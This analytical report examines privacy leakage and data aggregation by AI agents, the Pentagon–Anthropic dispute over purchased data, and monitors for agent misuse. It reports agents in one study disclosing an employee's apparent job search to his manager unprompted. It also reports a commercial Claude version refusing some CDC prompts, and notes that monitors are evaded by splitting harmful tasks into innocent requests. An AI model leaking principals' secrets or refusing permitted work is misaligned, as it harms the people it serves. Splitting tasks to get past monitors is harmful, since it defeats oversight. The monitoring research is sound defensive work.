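An observer's score depends on its skill and luck as well as on how much the record reveals. If a record reveals 40 per cent of the answers, and the observer reads three-quarters of those correctly and gains 10 points from lucky guesses, it scores 40 per cent. A perfect reader with the same luck would get the same score from a record that reveals only 30 per cent. In Al Ameen's test on sixteen invented firms, always giving the most common answer was right in 479 of 1,842 cases. Gurung and colleagues count a task as leaking after a single match, so some of the leaks they count may be lucky guesses,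 while a weak observer would miss others.

They checked their results with a different observer, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, on 100 of the tasks. It found leakage from Qwen3-4B in 52 per cent of them, compared with 38 per cent for the original observer, so how much a set of queries reveals depends partly on the observer.

### Penalizing the revealing query

Gurung and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the actions that earn rewards. When they rewarded only good research, the share of tasks solved rose from 49 to 59 per cent, but leakage rose from 34 to 52 per cent. The agent had learned to search more, from about four web queries per task to seven, which gave the observer more queries to draw inferences from.

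Their remedy was to subtract a penalty for revealing searches. Running a full observer after every search would have been too expensive, so they trained a small model to estimate the probability, P, that a set of queries leaks. It scores each new batch of queries by itself and together with recent ones:

- direct penalty = max(0, P(new batch) − 0.5)
- mosaic penalty = max(0, P(earlier and new) − max(P(earlier), 0.5))

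The agent loses the larger of the direct penalty and the mosaic penalty. Suppose the small model estimates a 20 per cent chance of leaking from Marlow's third query alone, 45 per cent from the first two together, and 85 per cent from all three. The direct penalty is zero and the mosaic penalty is 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35, so the agent loses 0.35 for the third query even though it is harmless by itself. The reward for finding the right document is 1.25.

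With this penalty, leakage fell to 6.5 per cent, while the agent still solved 58 per cent of the tasks. It searched about five times per task, more than before any training, so the drop in leakage didn't come from searching less. It named the company in 17 per cent of its queries instead of 43 per cent, and included a percentage figure in 5 per cent instead of 17 per cent. Marlow's agent might learn to search for a table of all large British bakeries by turnover, which includes Finch without singling it out.

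Both parts of the penalty mattered. With only the direct part, leakage was 15 per cent, and a version that punished only what a batch added in combination did about as well. The mosaic part looks back only to the searches for the previous question in the chain, so it could miss a secret that leaked gradually over six questions. The small model missed about a quarter of the leaking query sets, and over a third of its alarms were false, but it was evidently accurate enough to train the agent to leak less over many rounds.

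A much simpler measure was to use software that checked the agent's outgoing queries and deleted any name the agent had seen in the private documents. This cut the untrained agent's leakage from 34 to 12 per cent, with no loss in tasks solved. Adding it to the trained agent brought leakage down to 2 per cent.

The subject of the agent's research was harder to hide. Opus 4.7 could still identify it in 76 per cent of the tasks after training, down from 96 per cent before. For Marlow, that alone could give away the secret, because a rival who knows that somebody is researching a bakery merger in Yorkshire doesn't need the price. A real search company may also know which customer sent the queries, so leaving out Marlow's name may protect it less than the test suggests.

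### Agents in a chain

Companies also connect agents in sequence, so that each works on the previous one's output. At Marlow, one agent might summarize the takeover plan, a second might add financial data, and a third might turn the result into a briefing for staff. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) measures the leakage from such a chain as the mutual information between the final output and everything the agents were supposed to keep private. In this example, that is how much someone who reads only the briefing learns about all the agents' private information combined.

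Call agent i's secret Sᵢ and its output Oᵢ, and suppose that the output reveals at most εᵢ about that agent's own secret. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri prove that for N agents:

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ 2ᴺ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ᴺ⁻²ε₂ + … + ε_N

For five agents that each reveal 0.1 bits, the limit on leakage is 31 × 0.1 = 3.1 bits, and the first agent accounts for more than half of it. The paper concludes that leakage grows exponentially along a chain and that companies should watch the early agents most closely.

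That conclusion is too strong. The formula is an upper limit, and a stricter one follows from the same assumptions, which are that the agents' secrets are independent and that each agent learns about earlier secrets only from the output it receives. Separate the last agent's secret from the rest:

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) = I(O_N; S_N) + I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N₋₁ | S_N) ≤ ε_N + I(O_N₋₁; S₁, …, S_N₋₁)

The last agent can't pass on more about the earlier secrets than it received. Applying the same reasoning to each earlier agent gives a total leak of at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N, or 0.5 bits for the five agents. Early and late leaks count equally in this sum, and privacy losses add up the same way in differential privacy.

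Neither limit protects against a reader who already has related information, like the neighbour who knew Ben's shift. A briefing that reveals almost nothing about Marlow's plan to most of its staff could still reveal all of it to someone who had seen the lawyer on the train to Hull.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also ran chains of two to five small open models on medical and financial questions. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the medical questions, the average leakage per agent rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. This increase is a reason to worry about long chains, but it doesn't confirm the formula, because the formula takes each agent's leakage as given and sets an upper limit on the total leakage in the final output.

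Training that penalized the link between each agent's output and its secret reduced those averages to 0.06 and 0.14. With five agents, the share of attempts in which an attacker failed to infer the secret rose from 21 to 70 per cent, while correct answers to harmless questions fell from 87 to 81 per cent. The secrets in these tests were mostly technical, such as numerical representations of an agent's private instructions, so it is uncertain whether the method would hide a takeover as well.

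### Known secrets and public facts

In all these experiments, someone had identified the secret beforehand. Patil and colleagues told their guards which combination was dangerous. The small model that scored queries for Gurung and colleagues had a list of the private facts, and the penalty used by Asif and Mohammadi Amiri requires examples of each agent's secret. An agent that researches a stranger on the web has no such list. The people running the dossier experiment could not have warned the agent that two date ranges would expose a volunteer's infidelity, because they didn't know about it.

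Refusing also achieves less when the facts are public. A caller may have no other way to identify employee 17 if Marlow's directory agent won't, but can look up a runner's race results without an agent's help. With public facts, the agent can withhold only the work of finding and combining them. That still gives some protection, because practical obscurity depends on that work being necessary.

The asker's purpose is also harder to judge. The guards that tried to guess Alice's aim were told to treat collecting most of a listed combination as a sign of hostile intent. But a process server and a violent former partner who both want the same woman's address may ask an agent for the same facts in the same order.

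Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control as the best single defence against compositional leakage. Software labels each piece of data, anything an agent derives from that data inherits the label, and a fixed rule blocks labelled material from leaving. At Marlow, every search based on the takeover plan would inherit the plan's label and be blocked before it reached the search company. This protection doesn't rely on an agent's discretion, but a strict version would stop the research agent from searching for anything useful once it had read the plan. Information-flow control also doesn't help with public facts, because race results and restaurant reviews carry no label, and somebody would have to recognize a dangerous combination before labelling it.

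In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether agents recognize such combinations unaided. They gave a single agent an innocent task and several sources that revealed something sensitive only when combined, without telling it what the sensitive information was. In their example, an employee asks for help with an expense report that will go to his manager. The agent finds a restaurant bill, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. It then tells the manager that the employee may be looking for another job.

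Six models completed 98 per cent of 1,000 invented tasks and stated the sensitive conclusion in 89 per cent, although no task required it. The rate rose from 79 per cent when two sources were needed to 93 per cent when five were needed. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, four of the models stated the conclusion in 81 per cent of the tasks, and in 70 per cent when told to disclose only what the task required. Additional training of one model, on a separate set of tasks, lowered its rate from 78 to 65 per cent.

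These agents could combine the facts, but stating the conclusion doesn't prove that they failed to see it was sensitive. They may have noticed and assumed that the reader would want to know. Their written reasoning offers a little more evidence. In 440 of 4,000 cases, or 11 per cent, the conclusion appeared in a model's reasoning but not in its answer. In some of those cases the model may have been discreet, and in others it may only have thought the point irrelevant to an expense report. The tasks also used the private records of the person the assistant worked for, to whom it has an obvious duty. An agent compiling a dossier works for whoever asked for it, and the person in the dossier usually doesn't know that it exists.

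## Bought data about Americans: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the limits on sale

Commercially available information is data about people that anyone, including a government, can buy. A single purchase can contain millions of observations, so the buyer has less need for an AI agent to search the web for them. The buyer still has to combine them, which AI has made much easier. In early 2026, this use of AI was one of two points in dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude.

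### What the Pentagon buys

Data brokers gather records from phone apps, websites, credit bureaus and public registers, and sell profiles built from them. Agencies rarely publicize what they buy. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil liberties groups in support of Anthropic, describes the military's purchases using official letters, memos and press reports.

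By January 2021 the military's Defense Intelligence Agency had been buying location data from US phones for two and a half years. It kept the American locations in a separate database, which staff could search with internal approval. US Special Operations Command bought Locate X, a product that lets users draw a shape on a map, see which tracked phones are inside and follow any of them elsewhere. The police in the *Chatrie* case took much the same steps, but they had a warrant and had to get the data from Google.

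Another broker, X-Mode, whose customers included the US military, paid app developers to add code that sent users' locations straight to the company. The apps included a weather service, a dating app and a Muslim prayer app. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that the prayer app had been downloaded more than 98 million times worldwide. Several military agencies have also bought netflow records, which log traffic between computers and can show which websites someone visits. One database of internet traffic on sale to the military grows by over 100 billion records a day.

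Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that if spies had used traditional methods to collect the data that brokers compile and sell, "it would be top secret sensitive".

### Why agencies don't get a warrant

US privacy statutes mostly regulate how the government obtains data, but they barely cover purchases. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant, court order or subpoena when an agency demands certain records from a communications or computing company, but it doesn't cover data brokers. The Pentagon maintains that its purchases also fall outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the main law on spying inside the United States.

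The agencies' own rules are looser. A Pentagon manual from 2016 lets staff deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe a departmental function requires it. The manual counts information as publicly available if the public can buy it. By that definition, a record of someone's movements over a month is publicly available once a broker offers it for sale to the public, even if none of her neighbours could say where she went on any of those days.

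In 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, issued a framework with extra protection for "sensitive" purchased data. A dataset can qualify by containing either a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information or more than a trivial volume of data on activities that reveal a "pattern of life" over an extended period. The pattern-of-life test is in effect a mosaic theory for purchases, since it depends on what many observations reveal together. But Just Security objects that the framework doesn't list location data as sensitive and leaves each agency to decide what the tests mean. The agency that wants the data therefore also answers Kerr's questions about how much watching is too much.

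### Anthropic's refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history, most of which neither side disputes.

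On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it didn't, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive refused on the 26th in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He noted that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Powerful AI, he wrote, could combine such "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full portrait of anybody, automatically and on a huge scale.

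Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in using AI for "mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)". According to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*, he said the story that it did was fake and repeated the demand that Anthropic allow its AI to be used for all lawful purposes.

Taken literally, the two statements are compatible, because Amodei was describing legal purchases and Parnell was describing illegal surveillance. They conflict only if analysing purchased data counts as surveillance, and Parnell didn't say whether it does.

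### Two designations and two courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

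In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. One of the two laws lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage sensitive military systems. Lin found that the department had justified its decision with a four-page memo. Its main claim was that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the military was using it, and she found that the government had since backed away from that claim. She noted that the official who wrote the memo had told Amodei "we are very close here" the day after Hegseth signed the designation. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. She struck down this designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

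The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in the case about the other law, ruling two to one on 25 September. In April it had refused to suspend that designation while the case went on, calling the legal questions "novel and difficult", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

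The two judges seem to have been considering different dangers. Lin was asking whether Anthropic could change a model after it was deployed, and the evidence was that it can't. A model could still refuse a task because of how its maker trained it, without any later change. Something like this happened in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That episode makes Katsas's worry more plausible, but that version wasn't built for government work, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

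On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now one designation is void and the other stands. Both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, so even a final ruling probably won't settle whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans.

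### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's deadline. The contract allowed "all lawful purposes" and listed laws that any handling of private information must follow. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics noticed that the contract didn't mention purchased data. On 2 March the parties added a clause that forbids "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by buying or using commercially acquired personal information. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes the text, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the same wording.

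This clause matters beyond OpenAI because the Pentagon accepted in writing that purchased data can be used for surveillance, which makes it harder to argue that buying data is never surveillance. On paper, the clause also gave OpenAI an explicit version of a limit that Anthropic had lost its contract over.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may remove much of this protection, as Tech Policy Press pointed out. Suppose an agency buys the locations of ten million phones around the world to find people who meet a foreign spy. An AI agent searches every phone's location history and flags forty phones, twelve of which belong to Americans. The agency can say that it was looking for the spy's contacts and found the Americans by accident. The ACLU and CDT say agencies have used this reasoning for years about data they collect in bulk, and then searched the Americans' records anyway.

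Critics also asked what happens if the rules change. A lawyer quoted by Fortune (2026) saw nothing in the published terms to stop the Pentagon from rewriting its own policies. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. The published text supports this more clearly for weapons than for surveillance, because it cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date but mentions only "applicable" directives for intelligence work. Such policies can change quickly; on 5 June 2026, the Trump administration replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, which included safeguards for purchased data, with one that promises respect for privacy but gives no details.

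OpenAI also said it had been assured that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement. This would keep its models away from some of the largest known buyers of data. But the clauses OpenAI published don't include this assurance, and according to The Intercept (2026), the company's shifting explanations that week raised more questions than they answered.

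### Is it surveillance to analyse what anyone can buy?

The case for answering no is stronger than it may sound. The seller is willing, nobody breaks in, and a retailer or a hostile government could buy the same records. It would be odd if the Pentagon were the one customer that couldn't examine them. It also has a good reason to do so, since it can hardly tell otherwise which of its own bases and troops the records expose.

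Unlike a retailer, the government can arrest people or put them on a watchlist. The intelligence agencies' advisers conceded in 2022 that purchased data increases the government's power and that officials could misuse it to pry into private lives. They added that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but smartphones had the same effect.

Solove distinguishes collecting information from processing it. The usual defence of purchases is that the agency collected the data without doing anything covert or coercive, but Amodei objected to the processing. A purchased trail may carry no name, but if the phone is at one house at night and at one school on weekdays, property records and a staff page may identify its owner. The agency then knows who she is and where she worships, even if no broker sold it either fact. Judged by what officials learn about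 people who are not suspected of anything, this is surveillance in the ordinary sense of the word, and whether it is "mass" surveillance depends on how many people they do it to.

Officials did this work before they had language models. Just Security explains that older tools, such as one the data company Palantir built for immigration officers, linked records through a shared identifier like a name or phone number. Language models can link records about the same person without one. An analyst can also start from a trait instead of a person, for instance by asking a model who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against immigration raids.

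Searching by trait would also produce many mistakes. Suppose a dataset covers a million people, of whom 1,000 will join a protest. A model picks out 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. These rates are invented and fairly generous to the model. The share of flagged people who really will protest is:

900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

So eleven out of twelve flags would be wrong. An analyst who trusts the software, or who fears blame for ignoring a flag, could still act on them.

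During the Vietnam War, the Army used some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, including civil rights and anti-war activists. At the price Paleka and colleagues measured, 100,000 AI-written dossiers would cost $10 million. Staffing is no longer much of an obstacle to compiling such files, though that doesn't show that today's Pentagon wants them.

### Who should set the limit

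Hegseth objected less to the content of Anthropic's limits than to a company setting them. He told its executives in February that their concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors would never hold "veto power" over his department. His objection has some merit, since voters can't remove Amodei and a term like "mass surveillance" has many borderline cases. One Pentagon official said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time for permission to make exceptions. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

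Anthropic argued that it knew its model's weaknesses and could refuse to sell the model for work it thought unsafe or wrong. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Lin wrote that nobody disputed this. A company that refuses to sell does not veto the work, at least while other companies will sell. In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks.

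Anthropic's objection also left out some surveillance that collects Americans' communications. Amodei's statement supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, which picks up many Americans' communications with people abroad. The ACLU and CDT cite press reports that the company didn't object to its tools being used on data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought neither the Pentagon nor a company, however well intentioned, was a good choice to write the rules. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found it reasonable for the Pentagon to want full control within the law, but blamed the lack of clear law for the distrust on both sides. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, instead thought the department's policies were sufficient and the quarrel was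 mostly about "personalities and politics". All three spoke to Axios for *AI's mass surveillance problem*.

Feldstein's view seems the strongest, because only Congress can set a limit that binds both suppliers and the Pentagon. A limit in a contract covers one supplier and lasts only as long as the contract, and the public may never see all of it. A limit in Pentagon policy binds every supplier, but the Pentagon can withdraw it. The argument for company limits is that Congress hasn't acted, so they are at best a temporary substitute for a law.

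### Could a supplier enforce it?

Anthropic could not have enforced its limit. Lin found that the company's usage policy for the military was "purely contractual". A monitor in the government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or their scores. If an officer had used Claude to profile a thousand Americans, Anthropic would have learned of it only if somebody had told the company.

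OpenAI says it is better placed. It runs its models in the cloud and doesn't hand them over, keeps control of its safety software, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the government. It expects to be able to verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines.

Verification would still be difficult. OpenAI's software would have to recognize surveillance of Americans in requests such as "group these trails by where the phones spend the night", which an analyst could also make about soldiers in another country. The records may not show anyone's nationality. The agency could also have the model write ordinary data-processing code and run it elsewhere. Cleared staff could notice more than software if they see enough of the work.

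If OpenAI did find a violation, its stated remedy is to terminate the contract. That might be expensive, since Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The appeals court's ruling makes the threat of designation more credible, and a supplier that suspects a breach now has a financial reason not to investigate closely.

### Does *Chatrie* reach purchases?

The agencies maintain that they can still buy location data without a warrant, even though, under *Chatrie*, obtaining two hours of it from Google is a search. They read *Carpenter*, and now *Chatrie*, as applying only when the government compels a company to hand over records. The Defense Intelligence Agency called *Carpenter* "narrow" in its 2021 memo. A year later, the intelligence agencies' advisers listed further arguments, including that intelligence work is a special need and that a seller can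 consent to the sale without asking the people the data describes.

A judge might also conclude that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in data that is openly for sale. A broker's customers can already see that data, whereas Google didn't offer Location History data to the general public.

The opposite answer starts from Kagan's reasoning, which focused on what location records reveal and on the government's access to a database that covers everyone at every hour. Both concerns apply equally whether the agency uses a warrant or buys the records. And if Chatrie kept his privacy in his data after giving it to Google, it is hard to see why a company could end someone's privacy by selling the data. Similarly, a landlord's right to sell a block of flats doesn't let him consent to a police search of a tenant's home.

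Gorsuch's separate opinion could support either side. If location data is a person's own property, like a diary, a broker may have no right to sell it to the police. But users of a weather app have usually accepted terms that let its maker share their data, and a judge who treats the data as their property might hold them to those terms.

On balance, Kagan's reasoning fits purchases of location data better than the agencies admit. Their strongest argument is that the data is on open sale, but that argument is circular, because it lets brokers decide what the Fourth Amendment protects by choosing what to sell. A clear ruling may be a long way off, since people rarely learn that an agency has bought their data, and the government often invokes secrecy to have lawsuits over such purchases dismissed. The issue is more likely to reach a judge through an ordinary criminal trial in which police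 used purchased records. Even if the defendant won, the ruling might cover only location data and leave agencies free to buy browsing and spending records.

### Counting records

US law restricts some sales of Americans' data to foreign buyers. The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, limits transfers to countries of concern once the data exceeds numerical thresholds, and it is stricter about sensitive government locations. The rule is based on the idea that data anyone can buy may become dangerous intelligence if a country of concern obtains it. That idea is hard to reconcile with the claim that purchased data is too ordinary to count as surveillance. It doesn't prove that US agencies should face the same limit, since they are supposed to use the data to protect Americans.

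A threshold has one great practical merit. A broker can count the people in a dataset before selling it, but can't know what the buyer already has. Unfortunately, the count measures only part of the danger. The number of people a buyer could name is roughly:

people in the dataset × share of them the buyer can identify

Suppose a rule restricted sales of location data on more than 5,000 phones. (This figure and the ones below are invented.)

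| Dataset | Phones | Share the buyer can name | People named | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month of detailed trails | 4,000 | 80% | 3,200 | No |
| One rough position each | 50,000 | 0.1% | 50 | Yes |

The rule would stop the safer sale and allow the more dangerous one. Four records of where a phone was and when are enough to single out most people in a large phone dataset, so the length and detail of each trail matter at least as much as the number of phones. The number of phones also doesn't measure how much harm each trail could do, and one that leads to a witness in hiding could do more than the other 3,999 combined.

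Buyers could also split their orders. Two purchases of 4,000 phones each are below the limit, even though their total exceeds it, so a regulator would have to add up sales across brokers and front companies. And a buyer could combine a small set of location trails with property records or stolen customer lists after the sale, when the seller has already finished counting.

Stricter treatment of sensitive government locations makes sense for the same reasons. When the secret is a place or a unit, data from a few phones can reveal it, as the running logs from Jordan and Bahrain showed, so a high threshold would not protect it.

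The United Kingdom has a category for bulk datasets in which people have low or no expectation of privacy. It sorts data by how much privacy people expect instead of by how many people it covers, which is closer to the question US courts ask about searches. It would rightly treat a published list of company directors differently from the same number of medical files. But it handles aggregation poorly, because people may expect little privacy in a professional register, a set of race results or a collection of public posts, and a great deal in the profile an AI agent could build from all three. An official who assesses each dataset separately could approve all three without considering the profile.

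### Bills in Congress

In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act with support from both parties. The bill would have barred federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never took it up. Similar legislation, including the bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act, was pending in mid-2026.

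*Chatrie* has strengthened this approach. A ban on buying data that the government would otherwise need a warrant to get would expand each time the Supreme Court extends the warrant requirement, and it should now cover even short location histories. Congress wouldn't need to settle whether buying data is a search.

Such a ban would still regulate only the data that goes into the analysis, not how the data is combined. An agency could continue to use public posts, race results and property records, which require no warrant, and an AI agent can infer a person's home and habits from these. The agency might also keep the data it bought before the ban.

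Congress could instead regulate the step at which an official attaches a name to a trail of data or searches a dataset for everyone with some trait. The Defense Intelligence Agency already requires its own managers' approval before staff search its database of American phone locations, so an agency can identify and record that step. A law could require a judge to make the decision instead. If an AI agent made thousands of such searches in an afternoon, a judge would have to review them all, so the agency would probably have to give the agent a much narrower task.

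## Who could detect harmful aggregation, and from what evidence

Suppose someone asks an AI agent where Nora Whitlock, who runs a city's planning department, spends her weekday evenings. The agent researches this in three sessions over two days. The city's website has her photograph and a calendar of committee meetings, which end at six on alternate Tuesdays. A choir's page lists her as an alto and gives the time and place of its Monday rehearsals. A running club posts the results of its Thursday races, and the property register contains her home address. In the last session, the agent combines these details into a timetable of her week, including the route she probably walks home from choir.

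Four parties might notice the project: the operators of the websites that hold the observations, the company that provides the AI model, the organisation that runs the agent, and an auditor or court that examines the records afterwards.

### What the websites see

The choir's web server records a visit to the rehearsal page, which singers and their families open every week. Nobody at the choir can tell that the same agent opened the running club's results five minutes later. Putting the rehearsal times behind a members' login would protect Whitlock better than most kinds of monitoring, but the choir has no obvious reason to think of this.

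The property register is slightly better able to detect harmful aggregation, because it can make people identify themselves before they search and record the names they look up. A search company may receive several of the agent's queries in order, as it did with Marlow's takeover. It could then guess what the user wants to know, though it wouldn't see the finished timetable.

Websites can also limit bulk queries. If the property register allows each user 200 searches a day, looking up the addresses of 100,000 officials would take one user 500 days, but the Whitlock project needs only one search. Such a limit makes it harder to profile a whole population but does almost nothing to protect a person who is already a target. Numerical limits on data sales have the same weakness.

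### What the model provider sees

The provider receives the user's instructions, the web pages that the agent passes to the model, and the timetable. If the user uses the same account for all three sessions, the provider can connect them, which no website can do. The provider can refuse the request, close the account or alert the police. It usually doesn't know who the user really is, what they already knew about Whitlock or what they will do with the answer.

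A provider also sees less when people divide the work or run, on their own computers, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each of them is safe.

A provider can notice more when it reviews more activity together. A single question about when a choir rehearses is harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on their context, and says the company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated exchanges. In one case, a user with apparent links to the Chinese government asked ChatGPT to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. A reporter covering the petition could have asked the same question. The model returned only public information,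 which didn't include the organisers' names.

A monitor that reviews a longer stretch of work has to decide when the work becomes harmful. An alarm when the agent opens the race results would come too early to justify action, and an alarm after it delivers the timetable would come too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests the timing of alarms on about 6,200 records of agents at work. A monitor passes only if its first alarm falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. All the monitors did poorly on this test when a harmful task had been divided into innocent-looking requests, though they did better on the usual measures, which ignore timing. Kerr had raised much the same difficulty about police surveillance.

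### From one session to many accounts

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compares a monitor that judges each session separately with one that keeps a running inventory for each user. For the inventory, experts list the components that a particular kind of misuse requires. After each session, a language model checks the agent's output and permanently ticks off any components it contains. The system flags the user once enough of a list is complete. A list for stalking might include a home address, a regular appointment and a time when the target is alone. Whitlock's address from one session and her choir practice from another would count toward the same list.

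The monitor that assessed sessions separately caught 44.6 per cent of the misuse in the test, and the inventory caught 75 per cent. The session monitor's alarms were correct 96.2 per cent of the time, and the inventory's were correct about 95 per cent of the time, a figure inferred from its published scores.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, looked for patterns across accounts. A monitor that needs little compute scores every conversation, and software groups similar conversations, regardless of account. If a group looks suspicious enough overall, a language model reads its most suspicious conversations together. This happens so rarely that about 99 per cent of traffic has no noticeable delay. The researchers tested the system on cyberattacks hidden among harmless conversations, with a hundred harmless conversations for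 each harmful one.

| What the monitor reviews | Misuse caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately (Isak and Dressman) | 44.6% | about 1.8% |
| All of one user's sessions (Isak and Dressman) | 75% | about 3.6% |
| Each conversation separately (Brown and colleagues) | 55% | 1.47% |
| Similar conversations across accounts (Brown and colleagues) | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The false alarm rates for Isak and Dressman are estimates that assume half of their 336 test cases were attacks. The two studies used different tasks, so only rows from the same study are comparable. Detection improved with a wider view in both studies, but in Isak and Dressman's the wider view also seems to have doubled the false alarms. In Brown and colleagues' study, the improvement shrank as harmless traffic grew. They caught between 81 and 87 per cent of the attacks when there were only ten harmless conversations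 for each harmful one.

Neither study tested dossiers, which are probably harder to detect. An expert can list the parts of a fake login page and the e-mail that leads to it, and few people have an innocent reason to need them all, whereas many have an innocent reason to collect facts about an official. If Whitlock has just approved an unpopular stadium, hundreds of residents and reporters may look her up in the same week. A monitor that groups similar conversations would put them together with the one person planning to follow her home.

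### One correct alert in 1,100

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest:

- correct alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- false alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000
- share correct: 90 / (90 + 100,000) ≈ 1 in 1,100

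If a person needs ten minutes to check an alert, the provider needs about 2,100 reviewers working eight hours a day to find those 90 sessions. It can't reasonably close accounts based on an alert alone, because it would punish about 1,100 innocent users for each guilty one.

The 96.2 per cent in the *Magnet* study comes from a test where a large share of the cases were harmful. In traffic with 100 harmful sessions among 10 million, a monitor with the same catch rate and a false alarm rate of 1.8 per cent would be right about once in 4,000 alerts.

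A second review changes the picture a great deal. Suppose a slower and more expensive model rereads every flagged session, and again catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

| Stage | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first review | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| After a second review with 1% false alarms | 81 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 |
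| After a second review with 10% false alarms | 81 | 10,000 | 1 in 124 |

With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, 23 people could check the remaining sessions, but nine more harmful sessions would be missed. The last row is probably more realistic, though. Harmless sessions that reach the second review, such as a reporter's research on an official, already looked suspicious to the first, and a similar model reading the same text will tend to make the same mistake. A second review helps most when it has new evidence, such as the user's other sessions. A provider could therefore run a check that takes little compute on every session and look at the account's history only after an alert.

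It would still have to avoid counting alarms naively. A user with twenty harmless sessions, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, has an 18 per cent chance of at least one:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

### What providers have found

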